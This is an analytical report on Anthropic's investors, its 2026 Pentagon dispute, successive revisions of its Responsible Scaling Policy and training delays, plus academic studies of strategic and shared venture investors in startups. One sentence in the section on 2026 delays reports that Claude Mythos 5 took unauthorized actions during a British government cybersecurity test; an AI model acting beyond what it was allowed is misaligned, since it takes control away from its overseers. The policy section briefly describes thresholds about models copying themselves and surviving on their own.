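| Lightspeed, Iconiq | The two venture firms contacted Anthropic's executives | Two unnamed people (Reuters) |
| Lightspeed, Iconiq | They discussed possible solutions with other investors | One unnamed person (Reuters) |
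| Unnamed investors | They asked contacts in the administration to calm the dispute | Two unnamed people (Reuters) |
| Amazon, Nvidia | An industry group they belong to wrote to Hegseth | Published letter |

The letter came from the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members also include Apple and OpenAI. It expressed concern that the Pentagon might impose such a designation "in response to a procurement dispute", but did not name Anthropic. Acting through the association let Amazon and Nvidia object without confronting a customer directly. The council and three other trade associations later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington appeal, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Some foundations and small investment firms also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though the docket does not show that they own Anthropic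 stock.

Jassy's reported silence with Hegseth may have been a failure to support Anthropic, since Amazon sells to the Pentagon and he had a reason not to argue. But one investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing, and another feared that speaking up would make the administration angrier. An investor's public silence is therefore poor evidence of what it wanted or what it told Amodei privately. Neither account describes what Google did, although Google owned about as much of Anthropic as Amazon did and, according to an open letter by OpenAI and Google employees, was negotiating with the Pentagon over the same demand.

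Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that groups representing workers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft urged those companies to refuse the Pentagon's terms, both for themselves and for the AI developers they invest in. The groups were asking the companies, as Anthropic shareholders, to use their influence in favor of Anthropic's limits.

In private, the investors complained mainly about how Amodei had handled the dispute. Some told Reuters that he had antagonized officials when he should have built good relationships with them, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". The investors' discussions focused on preventing a ban that would cover all Pentagon contractors. Some also thought Amodei could no longer back down without alienating employees and the customers his stand had attracted. No investor in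 these accounts is reported to have told him to drop the two limits.

### Opinions among smaller shareholders

*Fortune* interviewed six people who had invested in Anthropic, one of whom had recently sold. *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) names four of them. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected Anthropic's views on surveillance and weapons but was disappointed that it and the Pentagon were arguing about national security in public. He added that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities "with far fewer constraints".

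Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital supported Amodei and called him "a kind of champion of ethics in the AI era". Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic overall, because it had lost contracts but gained millions of supporters. He said Amodei would have been right even if the dispute had hurt the company. A fifth investor, who stayed anonymous, remembered a 2023 dinner where Amodei's body twisted as he talked about the dangers of AI. This investor thought language models would never succeed unless people could trust them. Mathews does not describe the sixth investor's opinion.

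Six people cannot represent about 270 shareholders, and those who agree to an interview may have stronger opinions than the rest. Some of the six invested indirectly, through vehicles that pool several people's money. Mathews notes that the largest investors' views would count for more, and none of them gave *Fortune* an interview on the record. But the interviews show that Anthropic's shareholders had no common position that anyone could impose. Amodei had talked openly about safety for years, which probably attracted investors more willing than most to accept a loss for it.

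### The contract and the sales at risk

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract itself. Its annual revenue, projected from current sales, was about $19 billion in early March, up from $14 billion a few weeks before. The full $200 million was roughly 1% of that, or about half a percent if spread evenly over two years. Russell expected little harm because the dispute concerned "really just one contract".

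The designation threatened Anthropic's sales to businesses, many of which also sold to the government. Businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, or some $15 billion a year at the March rate. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

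Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full restrictions would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It expected its 2026 revenue to fall by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of the contract. The company had an interest in giving a high estimate, and nobody knows how accurate it was because Lin blocked the restrictions within a month. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year was well above the March rate, so the dispute did not stop it from growing.

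Investors worried more about the designation than about the contract because of these numbers. Anthropic was expected to go public within the year, and its share price would depend on sales to businesses. An investor who thought Claude should never control a weapon could still want Amodei to resolve the dispute with the Pentagon.

### What the investors could have done

Persuasion was the easiest way for investors to influence Anthropic. Amazon had a contractual right to advise the company, and Amodei talked to his main investors anyway. On March 3 he told a group of them that Anthropic would keep working toward a solution with the Pentagon. Anthropic was then still exchanging draft contract language with Michael. The investors may have encouraged the exchange, but it had begun in December, and Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions before any investor is reported to have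 stepped in.

When investors lobbied officials, they put less pressure on Anthropic, because they were asking the government to change its behavior. There is no evidence of how much this lobbying achieved. By mid-April, senior White House officials were discussing cooperation with Amodei on Mythos, a new Anthropic model that the company was offering for cybersecurity work. The government's interest in Mythos probably did more to improve relations than any investor's phone call.

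Investors could also have refused to provide more money. In February, Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation, so a refusal would not have hurt it immediately. But it was arranging for employees to sell shares to investors, and canceling that sale would have cost its staff a lot of money, as it would have at OpenAI in 2023. No investor is reported to have threatened to block the sale, and in May investors bought more stock at about two and a half times the February valuation.

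Amazon and Google could have done the most damage by withholding compute. There is no sign that either considered this, but the government might have forced them to do it. If Hegseth's order to contractors had been lawful, they would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, whatever they thought of Anthropic's limits. A developer that gets its compute from military contractors is therefore exposed to government pressure on those suppliers as well as pressure from the suppliers themselves. Having three such suppliers does not protect the developer if one order can apply to all of them.

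### How far the case generalizes

Anthropic kept both limits, and its investors did not make it give them up. This is evidence of independence, because the company's leaders rejected a demand even though they could have ended the conflict by accepting it. But Anthropic had several advantages that few other developers have.

Anthropic had fast-growing revenue from other customers. A startup that earned a fifth of its income from the Pentagon, or needed a new funding round that spring, would have had to listen much more carefully to anyone who could provide the money. Safe Superintelligence, which has no revenue, would be even more exposed to pressure from investors.

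Anthropic also won a great deal of public support. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and the company gained more new users the following Monday than on any previous day. Employees of rival companies signed letters supporting it. Most safety decisions, such as spending three more months testing a model for rare failures, are harder for the public to understand than a refusal to build autonomous weapons, and few of them attract new customers.

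The investors also had a financial interest in defeating the designation. It threatened the value of their shares, and Hegseth's order threatened Anthropic's dealings with the investors that sell to the military. They might have behaved differently if the Pentagon had offered Anthropic a large new contract in exchange for dropping the limits, because a refusal would then have cost them money and there would have been no outside threat to fight.

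The limits covered only two uses, which the Pentagon said it did not want, and they did not slow the training or release of any model. Anthropic also revised its safety framework in the same months. Those rules, which the next section covers, have a much more direct effect on how fast the company can grow.

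## Safety commitments under pressure to grow

In September 2023, Anthropic committed in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026. There is no report of an investor asking for the change, and later that year Anthropic held up training twice although it had not promised to. A developer that has to keep growing may weaken a safety rule before anyone demands it. It may also do so for reasons unrelated to its investors, and outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

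### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) built the first version around AI safety levels (ASLs), modeled loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Each level described what a model could do and which safeguards it needed. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own, or if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to improve its security until criminals and terrorists were unlikely to be able to steal the model.

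Anthropic would test a model every three months, and also whenever its effective compute (a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips) had grown fourfold. It aimed to design tests that a model would trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that didn't trigger one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be short of that point. If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training. If the model had already exceeded the next level, the company would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

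Anthropic's general commitment was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. It also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". In a footnote, it said that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose such a risk. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

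The board could amend all of this after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the promise depended on the directors' willingness to keep it. The promise doesn't seem to have deterred investors, since Amazon first invested the same month. But it restricted Anthropic little in 2023, because the company thought the ASL-3 rules might start to matter "in the next year or two".

### Eight revisions

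The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, covers eight revisions.

| Version | Date | Main change affecting pauses or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept the promise to pause, but tested every six months and dropped the sixfold margin |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
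| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaced the general promise to pause with narrower, conditional ones |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
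| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefined the threshold for automated AI research |

Anthropic gave a technical reason for each of the early changes to its rules. It said, for example, that testing every three months had made its teams rush, and that nobody could yet calculate a reliable safety margin. These reasons are plausible, but several of the changes also made the rules easier to meet shortly before those rules applied. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first used ASL-3 safeguards.

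Version 2.2 still required Anthropic to pause training a model that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. But it contained a footnote on competitors, carried over from an earlier version, that contradicted the one from 2023. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would then add little to the total risk. In that case, it would have to admit how high that risk was and press the US government to regulate. The list of governance commitments also no longer included the promise to arrange the company's finances for a pause.

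### What version 3 changed

Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy on February 24, 2026, the day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum over military use. The ultimatum probably did not cause the rewrite, which replaced the whole policy and must have taken much longer than a day to prepare.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for it. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be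 unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that the security needed to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Anthropic thought that making the higher levels easy to meet would betray the policy's purpose, so it instead divided its safeguards into two lists. The first contains measures it planned to take whatever other developers did. The second contains more demanding measures that it recommended for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

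In the policy, Anthropic says it separated the lists because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, those others would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

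An appendix sets out two cases in which Anthropic must still delay. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that helps double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
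| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| At least one close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The policy doesn't list the third situation, but it follows from the other two. It is probably the most likely, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and one careless competitor is enough to create it. Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to its executives.

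Version 3 did add some checks. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by citing the risks competitors already create, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. Under the old policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the RSP made such decisions and then informed the board and the trust. The trust can also now demand an outside review. These checks could give the trustees earlier warning of a problem, but none requires the company to stop.

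Anthropic also decides whether a model counts as highly capable. In November 2026 the research nonprofit METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The policy's test sounds similar, but it compares progress with the pace before AI contributed much to research, covers all capabilities, and requires signs that progress will accelerate further. Well-informed people could reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic has met the test.

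### How critics read the change

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, calls version 3 the most significant update yet to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will now release a model whenever it finds its own arguments for doing so reasonable. But he credits the company with admitting this openly, which he considers better than quietly breaking its commitments later or changing the policy just before a release.

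The board could always amend the old policy, so some readers had perhaps taken it as more binding than Anthropic intended. Anthropic had encouraged that reading when it announced the policy in 2023, writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. Employees, customers and legislators could reasonably have relied on that statement.

Anthropic's best defense is that making a promise it could not keep would have been worse than making none. If no company can achieve the security needed at the higher levels today, keeping the promise might have meant stopping for years while others carried on. However, Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise for the dangers it could control and made only its commitments at the highest levels depend on what competitors did. It already expected to meet its own industry-wide standard for the simpler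 biological threats, but even for these it described its safeguards as a plan and did not promise to stop if they failed.

### Delays and launches in 2026

Anthropic acted more cautiously after February than the new text required. It withheld wider access to Mythos and models of that class until June. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei later put the delay at four months.

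Two incidents came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government cybersecurity test. Anthropic then paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in September. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks in August after trouble with its models.

On September 12 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the whole industry to slow down. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic adopted the first step on its own, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the access would be permanent. The other two steps depended on governments.

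Six days later, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering a new release before its stock market listing to respond to OpenAI. Amodei could consistently want everyone to slow down and still refuse to fall behind if they didn't. But if the report was right, the listing had become a reason to hurry, even though its date has no bearing on whether a model is safe.

Anthropic listed on November 19. On November 30 Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, but news reports disagreed about what he had delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) referred to both release and training, while Ortutay referred only to training.

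Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off "the pretraining of our next model" from November until January, a wait of six weeks or more (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first stage of making a model, so the delay will probably push back that model's release too, but it does not stop Anthropic from selling its current models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists "pausing model launches" among the company's other voluntary measures, which may explain why people confuse the pretraining delay with a pause in launches.

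Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided its next generation of models needed better alignment (training that makes a model act as intended) and better protection against theft than the company had at the time. The 2023 rule also made training wait for safeguards, but Anthropic now chooses when to apply such a rule, and it will judge for itself in January whether to resume.

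### What the delay cost

Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, so if competitors are as close as Amodei says, the delay could erase much of any advantage Anthropic has. The company would also have to keep paying for compute. The commitments it listed for the year after September come to $70.7 billion, or about $8 billion every six weeks. It could still use the chips to serve customers or improve existing models, but bills this large give it a strong reason not to wait long. The 2023 promise to arrange its finances for a pause would have been hard to reconcile with these contracts.

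However, selling shares to the public had made a delay much easier to afford, because the offering gave Anthropic enough cash to cover its commitments for many months. The new investors could not vote to restart training, so in this case a large sum of outside capital may have increased the founders' freedom.

The shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. The size of the offering implies that Anthropic has more than 16 billion shares in total, so the gain of $14.57 per share added more than $230 billion to its value in a day.

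This makes it hard to argue that shareholders punish every safety delay, but it is weak evidence that they reward delays. Rumors had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, though the company had not confirmed them. Buyers may have been reacting to those rumors or taken the announcement as a sign that the next model would be very powerful. The delay also did not affect current sales. Withdrawing a popular model would be a better test of shareholders' patience.

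Some readers doubted whether the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be using its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that making such a public false claim would risk an employee exposing it. Outside evaluators with enough access could presumably verify the delay.

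Other measures in the essay are harder to dismiss. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei suggested a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry when a model is significantly more powerful. He is willing to wait roughly four to six times as long if his competitors have to wait too.

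### Investors, competitors or the founders' own beliefs

Investors are the least likely direct cause of the February rewrite. Amazon and Google had no votes, and in accounts of the Pentagon dispute, investors worried about Amodei's diplomacy, not the RSP. Investors had also put $30 billion into Anthropic earlier that month, while the old promise was still in force. Some may have known a revision was coming, but many had invested in previous rounds, when nobody outside the company could have known.

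The board that approved version 3.0 included a partner at a venture firm, and directors chosen by the trust did not yet hold a majority. There is no public record of how the directors voted or what the trustees advised. A board with a majority chosen by the trust might have rejected the change, but the trust is not known to have objected to the policy after its directors gained a majority.

Investors may have had a more indirect influence. By 2026 Anthropic had planned its spending around rapid growth and was preparing to list its shares. A company that had promised to stop training after an unfavorable test would have had to warn buyers about that promise, and some would have paid less for the stock. Anthropic's leaders could have considered this without being asked to. If it influenced them, public documents would show little sign of it, so the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to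 think it didn't.

Anthropic told *Business Insider* that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The difference between Amodei's 14 days and his 60 to 90 days fits this explanation well. But a company that wanted to grow for its shareholders would also prefer to blame its competitors. Competition and shareholder pressure also overlap, because a developer that falls behind loses customers first and then the investors who were counting on those customers.

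The founders' beliefs could also explain the change without any outside pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a strategy he calls the Race to the Top, in which a responsible company sets an example that others copy to attract staff and customers. He thinks this works best if the company is in the lead. He also believes that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. Someone who holds these views might abandon a promise to stop even if the company needed no more money.

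Anthropic's founders once acted as if staying ahead of competitors mattered less. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, partly because it did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". In 2023 the company still rejected the argument that it could excuse its own dangerous models by pointing to those of competitors. By March 2025 it had accepted a version of that argument, and in 2026 it built its safety policy around it.

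Too much changed in those years to identify one cause. Anthropic's revenue and spending grew enormously, its competitors improved, the politics of regulation shifted, and its models came close to the thresholds. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior researcher. The company withdrew its promise when keeping it was about to become burdensome, as all three explanations would predict. Most plausibly, the leaders sincerely believed they had to stay near the front of the field, and growth made this belief easier to hold.

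### Two other developers

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks offer a partial check. Both companies adopted theirs within months of Anthropic's, and both have since made some safeguards depend on what other developers do.

| Developer | Source of money | How competitors affect its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Venture funds and strategic investors, then also public shareholders | May go ahead without meeting its industry-wide standard if a close competitor has weak safeguards |
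| OpenAI | Venture funds and strategic investors | May relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent, Alphabet | May adopt some safeguards only if other developers do |

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025 and said it would publicly announce any change made under it. Anthropic already had its footnote, which was looser in one respect because it could apply before a competitor had released anything. OpenAI's nonprofit has a safety committee that can halt a release, but under the clause the company could lower its standard before a model reaches the committee.

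Google DeepMind is the most informative of the three because it has no venture investors of its own. Since February 2025 it has presented some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, and has said that its own use of them may depend on whether others adopt them. It did this without a venture fund or an outside strategic investor among its owners, which counts against the idea that developers make their safeguards conditional only if they have taken venture capital.

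The comparison can't rule out pressure from shareholders in general. Alphabet is a listed company whose shareholders want its AI products to succeed, and Google DeepMind has to compete for Alphabet's money. The three cases also aren't independent. The companies read each other's policies, hire each other's staff and have talked to the same outside experts, so one may have copied a convenient clause from another.

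A better test would involve a leading developer with no shareholders, or one with investors but no close competitors, but neither exists. Safe Superintelligence comes closest to the second, because it has investors but no competing product, and it is not known to have published a safety framework. The existing frameworks fit the view that competition alone can weaken a commitment, but they don't show how much longer Anthropic would have kept its promise if it had needed less money.

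### The argument that corporate structure makes little difference

On the day Anthropic listed, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, published a broader version of the criticism. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, which states a similar mission for its AI work but has an ordinary corporation as its parent. All three say AI matters too much to leave to ordinary corporate incentives. Lévesque concludes that they nevertheless "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favor of their financial interests.

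She attributes this to the high cost of AI, which forces developers to keep raising money. OpenAI's net loss in 2024 was 134% of its revenue. Anthropic was much closer to breaking even but still had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. She doubts that companies under such pressure have the right incentives to put humanity first when doing so would hurt their business.

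These figures show why OpenAI and Anthropic need investors, but they don't explain Google's behavior, since Google can pay for its AI work with profits from its other businesses. If all three behave alike, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as competition for customers and researchers, than the need to raise money. That would be a more pessimistic conclusion, because a developer could become independent of its investors and still face the same pressure.

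The claim that companies resolve "any" tension in favor of money is too strong. Anthropic kept its two limits on military use even though it expected to lose billions of dollars by doing so. A defender of the claim could reply that keeping the limits brought in new customers and the later training delay raised the share price, so both decisions were good business. But the leaders could not have known that in advance. And if a profitable outcome proved that a decision was commercial, almost no successful company could count as having made a sacrifice.

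Amodei had answered a similar criticism in October. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, had posted nine reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment (reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz, 2026). They included version 3 of the RSP, about $500 billion in compute deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. Calvin also objected to the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

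Amodei responded with a list of decisions from the previous year that he said had helped safety at a high commercial cost:

- supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular;
- blocking many biology questions to prevent misuse;
- holding back Mythos;
- refusing the Pentagon's terms;
- supporting limits on chip exports and refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies;
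- giving 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

He argued that these far outweighed Calvin's examples. He called the compute deals and research spending ordinary business, and defended the new RSP as necessary for flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have better handled the draft bill and the comment about second place.

Some items on his list are stronger evidence than others. SB 53 and export controls also bind Anthropic's competitors, so supporting them may put it at little disadvantage. The biology filters, the sales it turned down and the months without wider access to Mythos are better evidence, because Anthropic bore the burden alone. But none of them stopped it from developing the next model, which is what the 2023 promise was about. The training delay announced a month later came closer.

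Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were expensive but thinks circumstances the public could not see forced Anthropic to make several of them. He adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. He also questions whether Anthropic needs the lead, since Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent from behind. If that is right, Anthropic could accept longer delays than it has so far. It will have to decide in January whether to extend the current delay, and that decision would be a much better test of its safety commitments if a competitor had released a stronger model by then.

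## What studies of many startups show

Anthropic, OpenAI and the other companies described so far are too few and too unusual to show what normally happens when a startup takes money from an investor with ties to its competitors. Researchers have studied the question in samples of hundreds or thousands of startups, most of which made drugs, medical devices, electronics or software. A typical funding round in these samples raised a few million dollars, while a leading AI developer needs billions, which few investors can provide. The results are therefore better evidence of how investors behave than of how large the effects would be at an AI developer.

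### Taking money from a company that could copy the technology

In *Swimming with Sharks*, Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt (2008) asked why a startup would take money from a strategic investor, which may want its technology, when a venture fund would be safer. They followed 701 American technology startups through 4,077 funding rounds between 1979 and 2003, and interviewed founders and investors. About one round in five included a strategic investor, and 55% of the startups took money from one at least once.

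The need for money mattered most. After controlling for industry, year and the supply of venture capital, the researchers found that a one-standard-deviation increase in round size raised the probability of a strategic investor by 10%. A similar increase in the need for factories and equipment raised it by 4%. Startups also protected themselves by taking strategic money more often in later rounds, when their products were harder to copy and their plans harder to redirect (a 4% effect), and in industries where trade secrets work well (2%). Strong patents made no measurable difference.

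One venture capitalist told the researchers that a startup should be strong and independent before it takes money from a corporate investor, or it "becomes a development arm for the corporation". AI developers have often ignored this advice. Thinking Machines, for example, had Nvidia and AMD as shareholders from its first round. It is also hard for developers to keep information from an investor that runs their computers and, in some partnerships, may use their technical secrets.

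According to the interviews, strategic investors often preferred not to have a board seat, because a director's duties to the startup could conflict with the investor's own plans. Amazon and Google have no directors at Anthropic. This keeps them out of its board votes, but going without a seat may not have been much of a concession.

The study records which deals took place but not what the investors did afterward. It shows that founders treated copying as a real danger, but it doesn't measure how often copying happened.

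Patents do seem to matter when the investor is in the startup's own industry. Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, examined 1,646 startups that raised money in the 1990s. Being in the same industry made a deal between a startup and a corporate investor less likely where legal protection for inventions was weak, and more likely where it was strong. Katila and her co-authors tested the effect of patents across all strategic investors together, which could hide a difference between competitors and other companies.

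Patents probably protect little of what makes an AI model good, so if this pattern held, companies that build competing models would rarely invest in AI developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested anyway. The developers most likely took the money because they needed more than safer investors would provide, which is the explanation Katila's team found to be strongest.

Startups can also rely on their other investors for protection. *Social defences technology ventures and funding partners* (Battistini, 2015) summarizes later research in which these relationships could make up for weak trade secrets or take the place of late timing. A strategic investor that misuses what it learns may anger venture funds it wants to work with again. That risk probably deters a cloud provider less if the funds' other startups depend on it.

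A strategic investor may also lose interest once it has learned enough. Ma's *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* found that companies tended to start venture arms after their own innovation declined. They chose startups that worked on similar technology but had different knowledge, used what those startups developed, and closed the arms when their own innovation recovered. One cloud provider in the FTC study likewise regarded its partnership as a stopgap until its own model could compete. An AI developer that plans its spending around such an investor could lose support just as the investor becomes a stronger competitor.

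### Cloud companies as investors in small startups

The newest research examines cloud companies directly, though mostly their investments in much smaller startups. *‘Big Cloud’ is Building Power via Pervasive Investments* (Kim and Widder, 2025) covers deals by Google, Microsoft and Amazon recorded in the funding database Crunchbase. The three companies had made 2,968 investments outside the United States, just over half of their total, so the total is somewhat under 6,000.

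Each was the only investor in 53–57% of its deals and the lead investor in 66–70%, compared with averages of 34% and 44% for Apple, Meta, Tesla and Nvidia. A startup whose only investor is its cloud provider has no other shareholder to take its side in a dispute with that provider. In the older sample of Katila and her co-authors, by contrast, 84% of the rounds with a strategic investor also included a venture fund, although the researchers had deliberately chosen startups that could attract professional investors.

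Many of the cloud companies' deals went through accelerators, programs that give very young startups small sums, advice and often free computing. Accelerators accounted for 53% of Google's deals and 60% of Microsoft's, which may explain why those two were so often the only investor. Amazon's share was 26%, so accelerators explain less about its deals. Amazon offered generative AI startups $300,000 in cloud credits, three times what it offered others, and Google required startups in some of its programs to use its cloud.

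In *Funding the AI Cloud*, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, studied the same three companies from 2011 to 2024. It found that 42% of their investments went through accelerators or similar programs, and that such ties could turn a startup into a long-term cloud customer.

These counts support the worry about dependence only indirectly. Neither analysis compares startups that took cloud companies' money with similar ones that did not, so they can't show whether the money changed anyone's research or made switching clouds harder. Kim and Widder, who want governments to separate the cloud businesses from the rest of these companies, interpret the pattern as a deliberate strategy. A simpler explanation for many of the small deals is that free credits are a cheap way to find customers. Both explanations could be true, and in either case a startup that builds its software around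 one cloud is tied to it.

### When competitors share a venture fund

Several funds own parts of more than one leading AI developer, and investing in competitors is common in other industries too. In *Exposed*, Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues (2015) studied all 147 venture-backed American startups that tried to develop devices for minimally invasive surgery over a 22-year period. In an average year, 53% of them shared an investor with a direct competitor. All the venture capitalists the researchers interviewed said that some funds back competitors, but each denied that their own firm did.

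The researchers counted how many new devices each startup got approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Sharing an investor with one competitor was associated with 30% fewer approvals a year. At that rate, a company that would otherwise have introduced a product every two years would introduce one about every three. The researchers attribute this to investors passing on to competitors what they learn about designs and regulators' demands. A startup has to be open with its investors, and it can't stop them from backing a competitor later.

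The loss in approvals depended heavily on which company the shared investor favored. A startup had 55% fewer approvals if the investor had funded it in fewer rounds than the competitor, and almost no loss if the investor had funded it in more. The loss was 43% with a high-status investor and 22% otherwise.

The study controlled for funding, age and patents, but investors don't choose startups at random. A weak startup might attract less commitment and also produce fewer devices. The main results largely held among startups that had raised money before they had any patents, when investors knew less about their quality. The researchers did not observe the leaks directly.

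Li, Liu and Taylor (2023), in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, found another way a shared investor can hurt a startup. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How common ownership of start-ups improves innovation efficiency*, their sample covered 1,045 drug projects in the first phase of human trials, run by 481 American startups with money from 764 venture firms. When a competitor made progress on a closely related drug, a startup that was behind and shared an investor with that competitor became less likely to advance its own project or raise venture money. Investors also steered such startups toward different projects.

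These effects were stronger where research cost more, which suggests that the investors wanted to avoid paying twice for similar work. They were also stronger where the technologies were more alike and competition was already weaker, which suggests that investors wanted more market power for the surviving project. An earlier version by Li, Liu and Taylor found that 39% of the startups shared an investor with a close competitor, but that this harmed competition only in markets with few competitors and when investors had larger stakes. The final paper concludes that shared ownership probably benefits society overall because less money goes to duplicate research. For the founder of the lagging company, though, an investor's other holdings still influenced which research continued.

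The best evidence against the worry comes from *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth* (Eldar and Grennan, 2023). A director who sits on two startups' boards may hear of an opportunity that both could use, and could be sued for giving it to one of them. American states began letting companies waive this liability in different years, so the researchers could compare startups before and after each change. After the changes, funds invested more within single industries and placed the same people on more boards. Startups in those portfolios raised more money, failed less often and were more likely to reach a successful sale or stock market listing. This seemed to be mainly because the shared directors carried useful information from one company to another.

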